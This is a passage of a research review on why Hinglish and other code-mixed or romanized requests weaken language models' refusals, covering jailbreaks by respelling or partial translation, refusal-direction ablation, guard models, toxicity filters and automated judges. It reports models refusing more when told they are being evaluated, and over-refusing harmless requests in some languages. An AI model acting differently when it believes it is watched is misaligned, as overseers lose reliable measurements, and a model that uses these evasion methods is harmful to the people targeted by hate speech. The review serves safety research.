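Averaged over the six models, bias scores were highest in Bengali (1.46) and lowest in Hinglish (1.30). The other four languages scored between 1.38 and 1.41, with English third-highest overall at 1.40, just below Hindi. According to the paper's abstract, however, English produced the lowest bias in these models. The paper's significance tests did find less bias in English than in every other language, but they use ranks, which need not agree with averages. Because the two methods disagree, the claim that safety training protects English is poorly supported.

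The score is flawed because it counts every preference for the anti-stereotype as zero. A model that prefers the stereotype by 2 in half the prompts and the anti-stereotype by 2 in the other half has no overall lean, yet it scores 1.0, which the paper classes as moderate bias. Erratic answers can raise the score as much as prejudice can, and a model's answers may well be more erratic in a language it handles poorly.

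The choice of models also weakens the link to safety training. One of the six open models is GPT-2, a 2019 model with no safety training in the modern sense. The study's other four systems are embedding models, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search and don't write answers. These models showed the strongest stereotypes in English. The study is a useful attempt to include Hinglish in a test of Indian prejudice, but it can't show that missing safety data weakens refusals in Hinglish.

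### Would more data be enough?

Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt that missing data fully explains the problem in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* They asked GPT-4 Turbo, in English, for 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states, then compared the castes and religions in the stories with census figures. They were looking for groups the model left out, not for hateful text.

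When the prompt did not ask for variety, General castes, the groups outside the government's categories for disadvantaged communities, were heavily overrepresented. In birth stories, their share was 34 percentage points higher than in the population in Odisha and 54 points higher in Uttar Pradesh. Asking for "another" or "a different" story reduced the excess in some states, and in Rajasthan, asking for another story left General castes underrepresented. Hindus were overrepresented in all four states for all three kinds of event, and in three of the states this persisted however the researchers worded the request.

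Seth and colleagues argue that a shortage of text is unlikely to explain why Muslims hardly appear, since plenty of writing by and about Indian Muslims is online. They suspect a winner-take-all effect, in which a group that is somewhat more common in the training data appears in nearly all the output, but they could not confirm this without access to that data. If they are right, adding more varied data might not be enough. Refusals may also work differently, and stories about weddings are weak evidence about whether a few Hinglish refusals would matter among many English ones.

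### Do models built for Indian languages refuse more?

If missing data were the whole cause, a model with extra training in Indian languages should refuse harmful requests in those languages more reliably than a general model. The best available evidence comes from Garg and colleagues, who tested four models, including Sarvam-M, which the Indian company Sarvam built by further training a Mistral model. The table shows how often the models refused when nothing in the prompt suggested they were being tested. The averages give equal weight to Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. The requests cover many kinds of harm, so the rates are not specific to hate speech.

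| Model | Harmful requests refused: English | Indian-language average | Lowest and highest Indian language | Harmless requests refused: Indian-language average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-M (24B) | 82.4% | 79.1% | 76.9% to 80.4% | 5.4% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 71.9% | 83.1% | 74.9% to 93.0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen 3 (32B) | 80.9% | 68.4% | 63.8% to 76.4% | 4.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 75.9% | 69.4% | 59.8% to 78.9% | 9.8% |

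Sarvam-M was the most consistent of the four models across languages. Its average fell about three points from English to the Indian languages, compared with 12 or 13 for Qwen 3, which fits the coverage argument. But Gemma, a general model from Google, refused more harmful requests in Indian languages than in English, and its average in the Indian languages was higher than Sarvam-M's.

Two findings qualify Gemma's lead. Its highest refusal rates were in Telugu and Kannada, where it also refused 12.5% and 14.5% of harmless requests, compared with 1% in English. A native speaker also checked a sample of the Telugu labels and disagreed with about a fifth of them. In each case, the automated judge had labelled the reply a refusal, but the speaker considered it compliant. The Telugu refusal rates are therefore probably too high for some or all of the models.

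A fairer test would compare Sarvam-M with the Mistral model it came from, because Gemma and Qwen differ from Sarvam-M in much more than their Indian-language data. *Inspect India Evals* is also inconclusive. Sarvam-M refused all five harmful prompts, like every other model, and resisted four of five jailbreak attempts, the same as an older Gemma. The high attack success rate of Sarvam 1 Base in IndicJR is weak evidence, because that model may have had no safety training.

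Garg and colleagues also found that models refuse more when told they are being tested, which complicates the coverage argument. When they added a note that the conversation was a formal safety evaluation and that unsafe responses would count as failures, Qwen 3's refusals of harmful requests rose from 63.8% to 88.9% in Kannada and from 80.9% to 91.5% in English. The gap between the languages shrank from 17 points to less than three, with no change to the training data.

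Some of this was general caution, as refusals of harmless Kannada requests rose from 6.5% to 11%. The note also comes close to an instruction to refuse. Still, Qwen 3 had evidently learned enough to recognise as harmful many of the Kannada requests that it answered without the note.

None of these requests mixed languages or used Latin letters, so they test only whether native-language training helps with native-language text. The best evidence on Latin-letter text comes from Arabic. In Zbib and colleagues' study, the Arabic models ALLaM and Fanar matched Llama 3 on harmful prompts in standard Arabic, but their refusals fell more than Llama's when the prompts were in Arabizi.

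Specialising in Arabic evidently did not protect these models when the Arabic was written in Latin letters. The coverage argument predicts this if their safety examples were mostly in Arabic script, though the models may also have understood Arabizi less well.

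## What happens inside a model when it reads a mixed or respelled request?

The models that researchers have examined internally often still represent a harmful request as harmful partway through the network when it is written in an unusual form, but they don't reliably refuse it. These are open models, because researchers need access to a model's internal numbers to see this. Most of the studies compared whole languages, and few looked at mixed text. Apart from one worked example about hate speech, the figures in this section combine hate speech with other harms.

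### From one familiar word to several fragments

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary usually has a whole token for a common word but only fragments for a rare one. "Design" is probably a single token, while "dezain" might become "de" and "zain", or "d", "ez" and "ain". These splits are illustrations, since each tokenizer has its own vocabulary.

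The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3 8B). Each layer updates a token's numbers using the tokens before it. "Design" is a single token that appeared many times in training, but "dezain" is split into fragments that also appear in unrelated words, so the early layers have to combine them. A model trained on enough informal writing can do this, and the rest of the sentence makes it easier.

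Aswal and Jaiswal call tokenization the root cause of the safety failures they measured. Their respellings targeted sensitive words and changed only four or five tokens in an average prompt, about 11% of it. They argue that a word that would normally help trigger a refusal then reaches the model as harmless-looking fragments.

The tokenizer also splits ordinary romanized Hindi words into fragments. In the hate-speech request that Aswal and Jaiswal analysed, the respelled version translated "discrimination" into Hindi rather than misspelling the English phonetically, and the tokenizer cut the Hindi word into five pieces. Hinglish in its usual spelling therefore contains fragments wherever it uses Hindi words, so fragments alone don't distinguish it from respelled Hinglish.

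### Which words pushed the model towards its reply?

An attribution score estimates how much one input token contributed to a given output. Both studies that scored mixed text used a method called integrated gradients. It starts from a blank version of the prompt and turns it into the real one in small steps. At each step, it measures how much a slight change in each token would change the model's tendency to produce the chosen output. The score for a token is then

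score = (token − blank) × average sensitivity along the way.

The tokens' scores add up to the difference between the results for the real prompt and the blank one. If a question about car design raised the model's tendency to give a certain answer by 0.6, and "design" scored 0.4, the other words' scores would add up to 0.2. The scores depend on which output the researchers choose, so the same word can score high for a refusal and low for a helpful answer.

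To compare sentences in different languages, Banerjee and colleagues replaced the raw scores with ranks:

rank-inverse score = 1 ÷ importance rank

saliency drift = English rank-inverse score − mixed rank-inverse score.

Suppose a word is the most important in the English question and the fourth most important in the mixed one. Its drift is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, where a positive value means the word lost importance. The measure is most sensitive to changes in the top ranks. A fall from first to second gives 0.50, while a fall from second to hundredth gives only 0.49, so a large drift may just mean that one other word overtook it.

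Banerjee and colleagues then grouped the questions by the replies they drew. When the English question got a safe reply but the mixed version got a harmful one, the weight on loaded words such as "parasites" and "disgusting" fell a lot. When both replies were harmful or both were safe, the weights changed little. The researchers conclude that the model no longer recognises the loaded words as toxic once the question is mixed.

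The main example, from Mistral, is a Hinglish question with the premise that immigrants damage historical sites. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for "immigrants" fell from 0.87 to 0.41 and the score for "deface" from 0.79 to 0.28, while "sites" stayed at about 0.5. Both words whose scores fell were still in English in the mixed question.

Part of the change in this example could come from comparing two different questions. The paper's text gives English scores of 0.92, 0.87 and 0.79 for "destruction", "immigrants" and "waste". The table beside the mixed question gives the same three numbers as the English scores for a Hindi word meaning "damage", for "immigrants" and for "deface". A question about waste is not a translation of one about defacing monuments. The paper shows its wider results as word clouds, in which larger words lost more weight, and reports no average drift.

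A more basic problem with the conclusion is that Banerjee and colleagues scored each word by its influence on the reply the model gave, and the two replies were different. The English scores measure how much each word pushed the model towards a safe reply, while the scores for the mixed version measure the push towards a harmful one. A word such as "immigrants" might matter more for refusing a question than for answering it. Its lower weight in the mixed version could then be a result of the model's failure to refuse rather than the cause.

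### Translating only some of the words

The word-replacement test avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on attribution scores. As the section on Hinglish described, translating milder words produced almost as many harmful answers as full mixing, while translating only the most toxic words produced far fewer.

Banerjee and colleagues found the toxic words by rating each question with an automatic toxicity scorer, removing one word at a time and noting how far the rating fell. They translated up to six of the words whose removal lowered the rating most. Translating more than two barely changed the rate of harmful answers. For the milder words, they translated up to five that fell between the 20th and 60th percentiles of toxicity.

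Translating the milder words was much more effective at preventing refusals than translating the loaded ones, even though it left the loaded words in plain English. So a failure to recognise loaded words in another language doesn't fully explain why models didn't refuse. Banerjee and colleagues infer that the context around a toxic word matters more than the word itself. This also fits their example in which "immigrants" carried less weight even though the word stayed in the same language.

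But translation can also make a question milder. In one of the paper's samples, "psychopaths" became a Bengali word for mad people, which is less of an accusation. In the sample for milder words, the researchers translated "fear" but left "parasites", an insult for people in that question, in English. The judge counted harmful answers, and a less hateful question tends to get a less harmful answer even if the model is no more likely to refuse. Counting refusals separately would show how much of the difference comes from milder questions.

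### Do the two attribution studies conflict?

Aswal and Jaiswal found that loaded words kept their influence on Llama 3 when left in English inside Hinglish. They scored the words at the embedding layer, where tokens first become numbers, and at layers 1, 8 and 16. In their hate-speech example, "hate" and "speech" scored high through the middle layers in both English and ordinary Hinglish, but the scores for the loaded words fell in the respelled version.

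In examples from Banerjee and colleagues, words lost weight even when they stayed in English. This happened to "immigrants" and "deface" in the Hinglish question, and to "destruction", "immigrants" and "waste" in a mixed Bengali question, where they lost between 0.4 and 0.6. The studies differ in other ways that could explain the results.

| | Banerjee and colleagues | Aswal and Jaiswal |
|---|---|---|
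| Model in the printed example | Mistral | Llama 3 |
| Prompts they examined | Safe reply in English, harmful reply when mixed | Mostly safe replies in Hinglish, harmful replies at least half the time when respelled |
| Output that the scores refer to | The model's own reply | A refusal |
| Loaded words left in English | Lost weight | Kept weight |

The most important difference is probably the choice of prompts. Loaded words kept their weight in prompts the model refused and lost it in prompts the model failed to refuse. The two findings are therefore compatible, but neither shows how often loaded words lose weight in Hinglish generally.

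One detail in Aswal and Jaiswal's example also fits the idea that context matters. They list "speech" among the words that lost weight in the respelled version, yet the printed request spells that word normally. The tokenizer should split it the same way in both versions, so the loss must have come from something else, such as neighboring fragments or the added Hindi words. Scoring one set of mixed prompts, including both successes and failures, against the same refusal would make the two studies easier to reconcile.

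### The layer-by-layer classifier test

Aswal and Jaiswal also tried to find the layer at which Llama 3 starts to represent respelled text differently from English. At each layer, they averaged the model's activations over all the tokens in a prompt and trained a simple classifier to separate harmful English prompts from safe ones. They then applied these classifiers, without retraining, to harmful and safe prompts in respelled Hinglish.

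| Part of Llama 3 | Accuracy on English | Accuracy on respelled Hinglish |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding layer | about 0.99 | about 0.50 |
| Layers 7 to 17 | about 0.99 | about 0.99 |
| Layers 24 to 32 | about 0.99 | about 0.50 |

With equal numbers of harmful and safe prompts, guessing would score 0.50. The researchers conclude that up to layer 17 the model represents harm independently of spelling, and that this representation breaks down in later layers. If so, fragmentation is only part of the explanation, because by layer 7 the model had apparently recovered what the tokenizer had broken up.

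However, the late layers could still contain the information even when accuracy is 0.50. The classifier gives each prompt a score and labels everything above a threshold as harmful. Suppose harmful English prompts score about 8, safe ones score about 2, and the threshold is 5. If respelling lowers every score by 4, harmful prompts score about 4 and safe ones about −2. The classifier then labels them all safe and is right half the time, although a threshold of 1 would separate the two groups.

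A shifted boundary could therefore produce the same fall as a complete loss of information. The difference matters because a model that still carries the signal might need only a small adjustment. Aswal and Jaiswal could have distinguished the two by training a new classifier on the respelled prompts, or by checking whether harmful prompts still scored higher than safe ones. A shift could still cause the model's own refusals to fail if they depend on something like a threshold set on English.

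The classifiers may have detected differences in subject rather than harm, because the safe prompts came from Dolly, a collection of general-purpose instructions, while the harmful ones came from collections of dangerous questions. Safe questions on the same subjects, such as one about the history of hate-speech law, would make a harder test. The researchers also didn't test ordinary Hinglish, so the late fall could come from the language mixing, the respelling or both. In one variant of a later retraining experiment, classifier accuracy recovered but refusals mostly did not, so high accuracy doesn't guarantee safe behaviour.

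### Does refusal have one internal form in every language?

If all languages shared a single internal signal for refusal, mixing them might do little to weaken refusals. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, looked for such a signal in 14 languages. They subtracted a model's average internal state for harmless prompts from its average state for harmful ones, which gives a direction in the space of the model's internal states. Earlier research in English had found that removing such a direction stops a model from refusing.

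Removing the English direction made models comply with far more harmful requests in every language tested. Removing directions from German, Chinese and Thai had a similar effect in the other languages, with compliance usually close to or above 90%. This is good evidence that the final step towards a refusal is much the same in languages where a model normally refuses.

Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining gaps between languages to harmful and harmless prompts forming less distinct groups outside English, but their own figures fit this explanation poorly. Llama 3.1 separated the two groups better in Yoruba (0.32) than in German (0.22), though less well than in English (0.50). Yet it complied with 82.9% of the harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German.

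The shared direction also has limits. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the test on one model, Qwen 2.5 (14B), with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The model complied with 5% of harmful requests in English, 25% in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. Removing the English direction raised compliance to nearly 100% in every language. Removing the Bashkir direction while the model answered in English left compliance at 6%, close to the original 5%.

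Ivanova concludes that universality is a matter of degree. The result isn't very surprising, since a direction computed from a language in which the model almost never refuses may have little to do with refusal. She also found that the Bashkir signal matched the English one best at layers 35 to 40, though she extracted the English direction at layer 30. A test at a single layer could miss a signal that appears elsewhere. The compliance rates count any reply that isn't a refusal, so they could include confused replies. The translations were also done by machine.

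The best evidence for a shifted boundary comes from *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026). The researchers tested three small models in 23 languages, including Hindi in its own script. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with plenty of online text, but 43.9% in those with the least. The researchers then scored every prompt along a direction computed from ten well-covered languages.

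For most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt had at least an 85% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, even where the model seldom refused. But harmful prompts scored lower in the languages with little text, so fewer of them reached the range in which models refuse. Resetting the classifier's threshold with one or two harmful and harmless examples from the new language often improved its accuracy. This pattern matches the invented example above and makes a shifted boundary a plausible explanation for respelled Hinglish too, although none of the 23 languages was mixed or romanized.

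In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) found a similar split between recognising harm and acting on it in Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer model specialising in Indian languages. At layer 11, the direction for harm was nearly the same in English and five Indian languages, with an average similarity of 0.90, where 1 means identical. The change that produced a refusal came mostly in the last layers and was almost unrelated to the direction for harm.

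Kompella and Mahajan also strengthened the harm signal while the model was writing. When they did this at every step, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and only 4% of the harmless ones. When they did it in a single pass, the effect disappeared before the final layer. The model could therefore refuse these requests, but its own harm signal was not enough to make it do so.

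The late layers of Sarvam-30B also depend more on language than the middle layers do. A classifier could identify the language of a prompt with 99.6% accuracy at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at layer 18. If Llama 3 works in the same way, a classifier trained on English might fail in its late layers on almost any text that isn't in English. The fall that Aswal and Jaiswal found would then not be specific to respelling or safety. This is only a possibility, because Sarvam-30B is a reasoning model with a different design.

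Ifebi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure. In an upstream failure, the model doesn't detect the harm, and in a downstream failure, it detects the harm but doesn't refuse. The work on Sarvam-30B and the 23 languages points mainly to downstream failures, but a model could have both kinds, particularly in a language it handles poorly.

### Four explanations compared

Researchers have offered four main explanations for why mixed and respelled requests get past refusals. They predict different things, at least in principle.

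| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Fragmented tokens | Respelling loaded words weakens refusals even in plain English |
| Safety training generalises less widely than ability | Models understand the unusual text but refuse it less often |
| Interference between languages | Mixed text is less safe than either language alone |
| Poor comprehension | Refusals fall and irrelevant replies rise |

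Fragmentation is consistent with the large effect of respelling on GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3. It explains less about why ordinary Hinglish sharply raised Llama 3's attack success rate before any respelling. A clean test would keep every letter the same and change only where the tokenizer splits the word, so that any weakening of refusals could be attributed to the splits. Aswal and Jaiswal changed the spelling, and often the vocabulary, along with the splits, so their evidence doesn't show that fragmentation is the root cause.

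The idea that safety training generalises less widely than ability has the broadest support. Llama 3 evidently understood most of the respelled requests that it failed to refuse. The results from Aziz and colleagues and from Kompella and Mahajan also fit this idea. This explanation is also the hardest to disprove, because almost any harmful answer to a request that the model understood would support it. It doesn't rule out fragmentation, since unfamiliar fragments may make a request look unlike the examples in safety training.

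Interference between languages has weaker support. In the Bangla experiment described earlier, mixing languages did far less damage than using Latin letters. Mixing also had a small effect on spoken requests in *SpeechJBB*, where average refusals fell from 81.5% for single-language requests to 79.3% for requests that mixed English with another language, and harmful replies rose from 16.4% to 17.0%. The best evidence for interference is the word-replacement test, though its request for a mixed-language answer may account for some of the effect.

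Gemma and Mistral often misunderstood respelled requests, which explains much of their results. In the speech test, deflections rose from 2.0% to 3.7%, so most of the lost refusals became deflections rather than harmful replies. GPT-4o-mini understood nearly all the respelled requests that it didn't refuse, so poor comprehension can't explain its results. A confused reply can also still be harmful. In one sample from Banerjee and colleagues, Mistral apparently took the Bengali word for "fear" to mean a kind of religious gathering, then accused the people who held such gatherings of intimidating others.

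Researchers could test these explanations for hate speech by comparing requests full of slurs and insults with calmly worded ones, each written in English, ordinary Hinglish and respelled Hinglish. If fragmented words are the main cause, respelling should reduce refusals most for the requests full of slurs and insults, and hardly at all for a calm request for reasons to exclude a caste from a temple. If safety training doesn't extend to Hinglish, both kinds should be refused less often in Hinglish than in English.

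## Do toxicity filters and automated judges recognise hate in mixed languages?

Toxicity filters often miss abuse transliterated into Latin letters, but mixing languages in their original scripts affects them less. Most tests of filters combine hate speech with other harms, and the tests that focus on abuse mainly use social media posts rather than requests to a chat model. Researchers have seldom tested automated judges on Hinglish, and the published tests don't give separate results for hate speech.

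### OpenAI's filter and respelled Hinglish

Aswal and Jaiswal ran the prompts from their Hinglish experiment through OpenAI's moderation service, a toxicity filter. It flagged about 61% of the harmful English prompts but only 7.39% (34 of 460) of the respelled Hinglish ones.

Since only 20 of the 460 prompts concern hate speech and discrimination, the 34 flagged prompts could include all 20 or none. Without a figure for Hinglish in ordinary spelling, it's also unclear how much of the drop came from the respelling and how much from the Hindi.

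The test covered requests but not replies. If a model answers a respelled request in plain English, the respelling does not affect a filter that checks the reply.

### Why not block text that looks strange?

Some filters look for unusual text instead of harmful content. They use perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a passage:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token).

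If a language model gives every token in a text a probability of 1 in 20, the text's perplexity is 20. Ordinary prose scores low and gibberish scores high, so a filter can block any text that scores above a threshold. Aswal and Jaiswal measured average perplexity with GPT-2, which was trained mostly on English.

| Form of the prompt | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original English | 57.3 | 73.7 |
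| English, reworded as a hypothetical scenario | 23.4 | 26.0 |
| Respelled Hinglish | 419.8 | 440.2 |

A threshold of 200 would probably stop most of the respelled attacks. But it would also stop most harmless messages written the same way, which scored slightly higher on average. Because the filter detects spelling rather than harm, it would shut out ordinary people who write like this.

A fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini wrote the harmless Hinglish, so 440.2 is only a rough guide to how real users' messages would score. A perplexity model trained on plenty of Hinglish would be fairer to those users, but it would presumably give the attacks lower scores too.

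### A filter that held up

The same paper also reports a contrary result. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image has a content filter separate from the model's own refusals, and Aswal and Jaiswal counted how many image requests each one stopped.

| Jailbreak instruction | Form of the request | Refused by the model | Blocked by the filter | Total stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | English | 34 | 39 | 73 |
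| None | Hinglish | 27 | 58 | 85 |
| None | Respelled Hinglish | 23 | 53 | 76 |
| Added | English | 7 | 57 | 64 |
| Added | Hinglish | 3 | 54 | 57 |
| Added | Respelled Hinglish | 5 | 51 | 56 |

Without a jailbreak instruction, the model refused fewer requests in respelled Hinglish than in English, but the filter blocked 14 more, which more than offset the drop in refusals. Part of that increase is automatic, because fewer refusals leave more requests for the filter to catch. The paper's counts are out of 110 requests in each form. Of the requests the model didn't refuse, the filter blocked 51% in English, 70% in Hinglish and 61% in respelled Hinglish, so it did at least as well outside English.

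With the jailbreak instruction, the number of blocks fell slightly, from 57 in English to 51 in respelled Hinglish, or from 55% to 49% of the requests that the model didn't refuse.

The filter may have remained effective because it examined the images. Aswal and Jaiswal describe it as a check on outputs, and a hateful image looks the same whatever language the user asked in. But their table refers to blocked prompts, so this explanation is uncertain. The counts also include gore, self-harm and propaganda, so they can't be used to tell how many hateful images the filter stopped.

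### Guard models on Bangla in Latin letters

A guard model is a language model trained to label prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. Kabir and colleagues tested three of them on the Bangla prompts described earlier: Meta's Llama Guard 3, PolyGuard (which covers 17 languages) and IndicGuard. The table shows how often each model flagged safe prompts and prompts in the "offensive" class, which contains most of the hate speech.

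| Guard model | Offensive: Bangla script | Offensive: mixed | Offensive: Latin letters | Safe: Bangla script | Safe: mixed | Safe: Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26.8% | 25.8% | 30.3% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 19.8% |
| PolyGuard | 62.1% | 56.4% | 28.7% | 2.3% | 2.4% | 5.6% |
| IndicGuard | 63.1% | 62.1% | 29.6% | 10.6% | 9.9% | 4.7% |

PolyGuard and IndicGuard detected less than half as much abuse when prompts were written in Latin letters, while mixing languages lowered their detection by six points at most. Llama Guard appears to improve slightly on Latin letters, but it also flagged a fifth of the safe prompts, up from 1%. It seems to flag more prompts of every kind rather than recognise abuse better.

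False alarms could be more common in practice, because 576 of the 698 safe prompts are customer complaints based on product reviews, which are easy to tell apart from hate speech. A harder test would include harmless questions about religion, caste or the meaning of an insult.

A higher detection rate in the "offensive" columns isn't always better. Kabir and colleagues count offensive statements as unsafe when they test filters, but expect a chat model to answer them usefully. A filter that blocks 62% of these statements also blocks questions from people who quote abuse to ask about it.

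A guard model can have this weakness despite high published scores. In tests by Bramhecha and colleagues, a version of IndicGuard trained only on Bengali classified 86% of Bengali prompts correctly. In tests by Kabir and colleagues, IndicGuard scored 76% on prompts in Bengali script and 57% on prompts in Latin letters. The two studies used different versions of the model and different prompts, so only the fall from 76% to 57% isolates the effect of the script.

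*CREST* (2025), another guard-model project, does test mixed-language prompts. But the prompts come from the attack by Yoo and colleagues, in which every language keeps its own script, so the tests don't cover romanized text.

Much of the problem comes from the form of the training text. Kabir and colleagues trained a small classifier on Bangla script alone and scored it with macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms, averages the result over the classes, and has a maximum of 100. The classifier scored 87.2 on Bangla script, 76.3 on mixed text and 39.4 on Latin letters. A version trained only on Latin letters showed the reverse pattern, scoring 80.2 on Latin letters and 44.7 on Bangla script. The first classifier therefore did badly on romanized Bangla because it had never seen it, not because romanized Bangla is especially hard to classify. However, the romanized and mixed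 prompts were machine-made, and real users spell less consistently.

### From early datasets to ToxGate

Researchers studied code-mixed hate speech before chat models became common. In 2018, Bohra and colleagues published a dataset of Hindi-English social media posts for hate-speech detection, and similar work on romanized and code-mixed Bangla followed in 2022 and 2023. Early Hindi-English detectors relied on hand-picked features, such as particular words, while later ones used multilingual language models.

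Research attention has still been uneven across languages. Kara-Isitt and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of all 205 papers from nine editions of a leading workshop on online abuse. More than 100 were about English, six to eight were about Hindi or Hinglish, and none were about Urdu or Bengali.

The task is still hard for recent models. *Indi-RomCoM* (Das, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on seven tasks in romanized Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati and Tamil mixed with English. Toxicity detection was one of the two tasks with the lowest accuracy. However, this result gives little evidence about the effect of mixing, because the toxicity texts were mostly romanized Indian-language text with a little English. Even at the lightest level of mixing, they averaged 0.81 or more on a scale where 1 means that Indian-language words have replaced all the English.

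*Conditional Reliability of Toxicity Signals for Multilingual and Code-Mixed Abuse Detection* (Chebolu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of what toxicity tools miss. The study tested three tools on two Hinglish datasets: Detoxify, a widely used English toxicity classifier; a classifier for abuse in Indian languages; and a fixed list of words and patterns.

| Tool | English profanity found | Romanized slurs found | Harmless slang or quoted abuse flagged |
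|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 98.5% | 6.7% | 62.8% |
| Indian-language classifier | 48.8% | 12.6% | 44.7% |
| Word and pattern list | 5.6% | 54.4% | 5.5% |

Detoxify found nearly all the English profanity but only about one in 15 abusive posts with romanized slurs. It also flagged most of the 199 harmless posts that used slang or quoted abuse. The Indian-language classifier found only slightly more of the slurs than Detoxify, while the simple list found over half.

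Chebolu and colleagues built ToxGate to use each tool only where it helps. A language model first turns the post into numbers. ToxGate then adds the three tools' signals, each multiplied by a "gate" between 0 and 1 that it calculates from the post and the signal. In simplified form,

combined = post + g₁ × English signal + g₂ × Indian-language signal + g₃ × list signal.

Ideally, g₁ would be high for a post full of English swearing and low for one in romanized Hindi. In practice, the gates mostly stayed near the middle of their range, so ToxGate slightly adjusts the weight it gives the tools instead of switching them on and off.

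ToxGate scored only slightly higher than the language models alone when it was trained and tested on posts from the same dataset. Its macro-F1, averaged over three datasets and four language models, was 91.3, compared with 90.9 for the models alone. It scored higher in 10 of 12 comparisons, but never by more than one point.

The gains were larger when the researchers trained ToxGate on one Hinglish dataset and tested it on the other. The average score rose from 56.5 to 63.2, but more than half of the total gain came from one of the eight comparisons, which rose by 28.6 points. Without that comparison, the average gain is about 3.5 points. ToxGate didn't help with posts in romanized Hindi, the text that the English tools handle worst. It scored 76.8 on them, and the language models alone scored 77.0.

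The low scores across datasets matter more than ToxGate's gains. Detectors that scored around 95 on a dataset of Hinglish headlines scored between 45 and 56 on cyberbullying posts. A high score on one Hinglish dataset is weak evidence that a detector will recognise abuse in another, and chat requests differ from both headlines and posts. The datasets also label abuse in general, including insults that don't target a protected group.

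### The same remark in another language

Developers and researchers also use general chat models to label hateful text. In the Urdu test by Kara-Isitt and colleagues, models labelled both the original texts and their own English translations. The two labels differed for 15.9% of texts with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the lowest rate, and 31.6% with Qwen 2.5, the highest. Models labelled only 2.4% to 9.9% of texts as normal in Urdu but not in English, so most changes were of other kinds, such as from hateful to offensive or from harmful in Urdu to normal in English.

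Translation quality accounts for some of the label changes. On a sample of 125 texts, GPT-4o changed 14.4% of its labels when given its own translations, 12.0% when given Google's and 24.8% when given those of a smaller translation model. Labels were most stable for the Roman Urdu and code-switched texts, though Kara-Isitt and colleagues treat this result as only suggestive, and a stable label can still be wrong in both languages.

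Phutane and Vashistha (2025), in *Disability Across Cultures*, compared models' ratings with those of people who face the abuse. They took 100 social media comments, 85 of them ableist (prejudiced against disabled people), and translated each into casual and formal Hindi. Four American and four Indian models rated every comment for toxicity and ableism from 0 to 10. A group of 175 disabled people, 45 of them in India, used the same scales to rate up to 20 comments each.

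The American models gave the ableist comments in English an average ableism rating of 8.56, compared with 6.97 from the Indian participants and 6.10 from the Indian models. The American models generally gave lower ratings in Hindi, while the Indian participants' ratings didn't differ significantly between the languages. The American models rated "What is wrong with you?" 8.32 for toxicity on average in English and 3.17 in Hindi. Gemini described the English version as blunt and insensitive but treated the Hindi one as a simple question about someone's condition.

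The Hindi for that comment could also be a sincere question, so the translation may explain part of the gap. Two Hindi or Urdu speakers outside the research team had checked that the translations kept the weight of the originals. Indian participants gave similar ratings in both languages, which supports their judgment, though the researchers recruited the Hindi raters separately.

The paper's abstract states that all the models were more tolerant in Hindi, but the results for the Indian models are mixed. One of them, Nanda, showed no significant difference on either scale. Indian participants found casual Hindi less toxic than formal Hindi because it could come from a close friend, while Llama and Claude rated it more toxic.

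The study used Hindi rather than Hinglish, and it covered only one kind of prejudice. Its findings still matter for refusal tests because several of those tests used GPT-4o, one of the American models, as the judge. A judge that is harsher in English than in Hindi could make a model's Hindi replies look safer than they are.

### How far can the judges be trusted?

Aswal and Jaiswal also report a larger human check of their judge than the one described earlier, with 1,380 replies in each of the same two conditions. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement, was 0.858 for replies to English prompts and 0.803 for replies to respelled Hinglish prompts.

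That is good agreement overall, but it is weak evidence of how well the judge handles hate speech. Only about 60 of the 1,380 replies in each condition answered prompts about hate speech and discrimination, so the judge could have done badly on those without lowering the overall figure much. The figure also doesn't show whether the judge tended to miss harm or overstate it.

The judges in the Bangla study, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, agreed less. Their kappa for whether a reply was appropriate was 0.56, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed on whether the model had complied only 48.2% of the time, largely because they treated partial answers and redirections differently. A third model had to settle 70.6% of all replies, and Kabir and colleagues report no check against human labels.

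The instructions Kabir and colleagues gave the judges could also penalise a proper refusal. They told the judges to expect a useful answer to every "offensive" prompt, but they had filled that class by sorting whole categories from older datasets by rule. The class therefore includes the hate-speech category of MultiJail, the test set that Yoo and colleagues used, which contains requests for offensive jokes about a nationality. A judge following the instructions might mark a refusal of such a request as inappropriate. At most 17 of the 314 offensive prompts come from MultiJail, so the effect on the averages is small, but those are among the few prompts that ask for hateful text.

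An automated judge's mistakes can make a measured hate-speech rate too high or too low. Suppose a model writes 20 hateful replies out of 100 in English and 20 out of 100 in Hinglish. If the judge catches 18 of the English ones but only 10 of the Hinglish ones, because it fails to recognise the Hindi slurs, the measured rates will be 18% and 10%, and the model will look safer in Hinglish even though it produced hate equally often in both.

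Suppose another judge flags every reply that mentions a religious or caste group. It catches all 20 hateful Hinglish replies, but it also flags 30 harmless ones that rebut a stereotype or name the group in a refusal. The measured rate is therefore 50%, two and a half times the true figure. Researchers can tell these errors apart only if people check both the replies the judge passed and those it flagged, separately for each language.

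### Has anyone counted the slurs?

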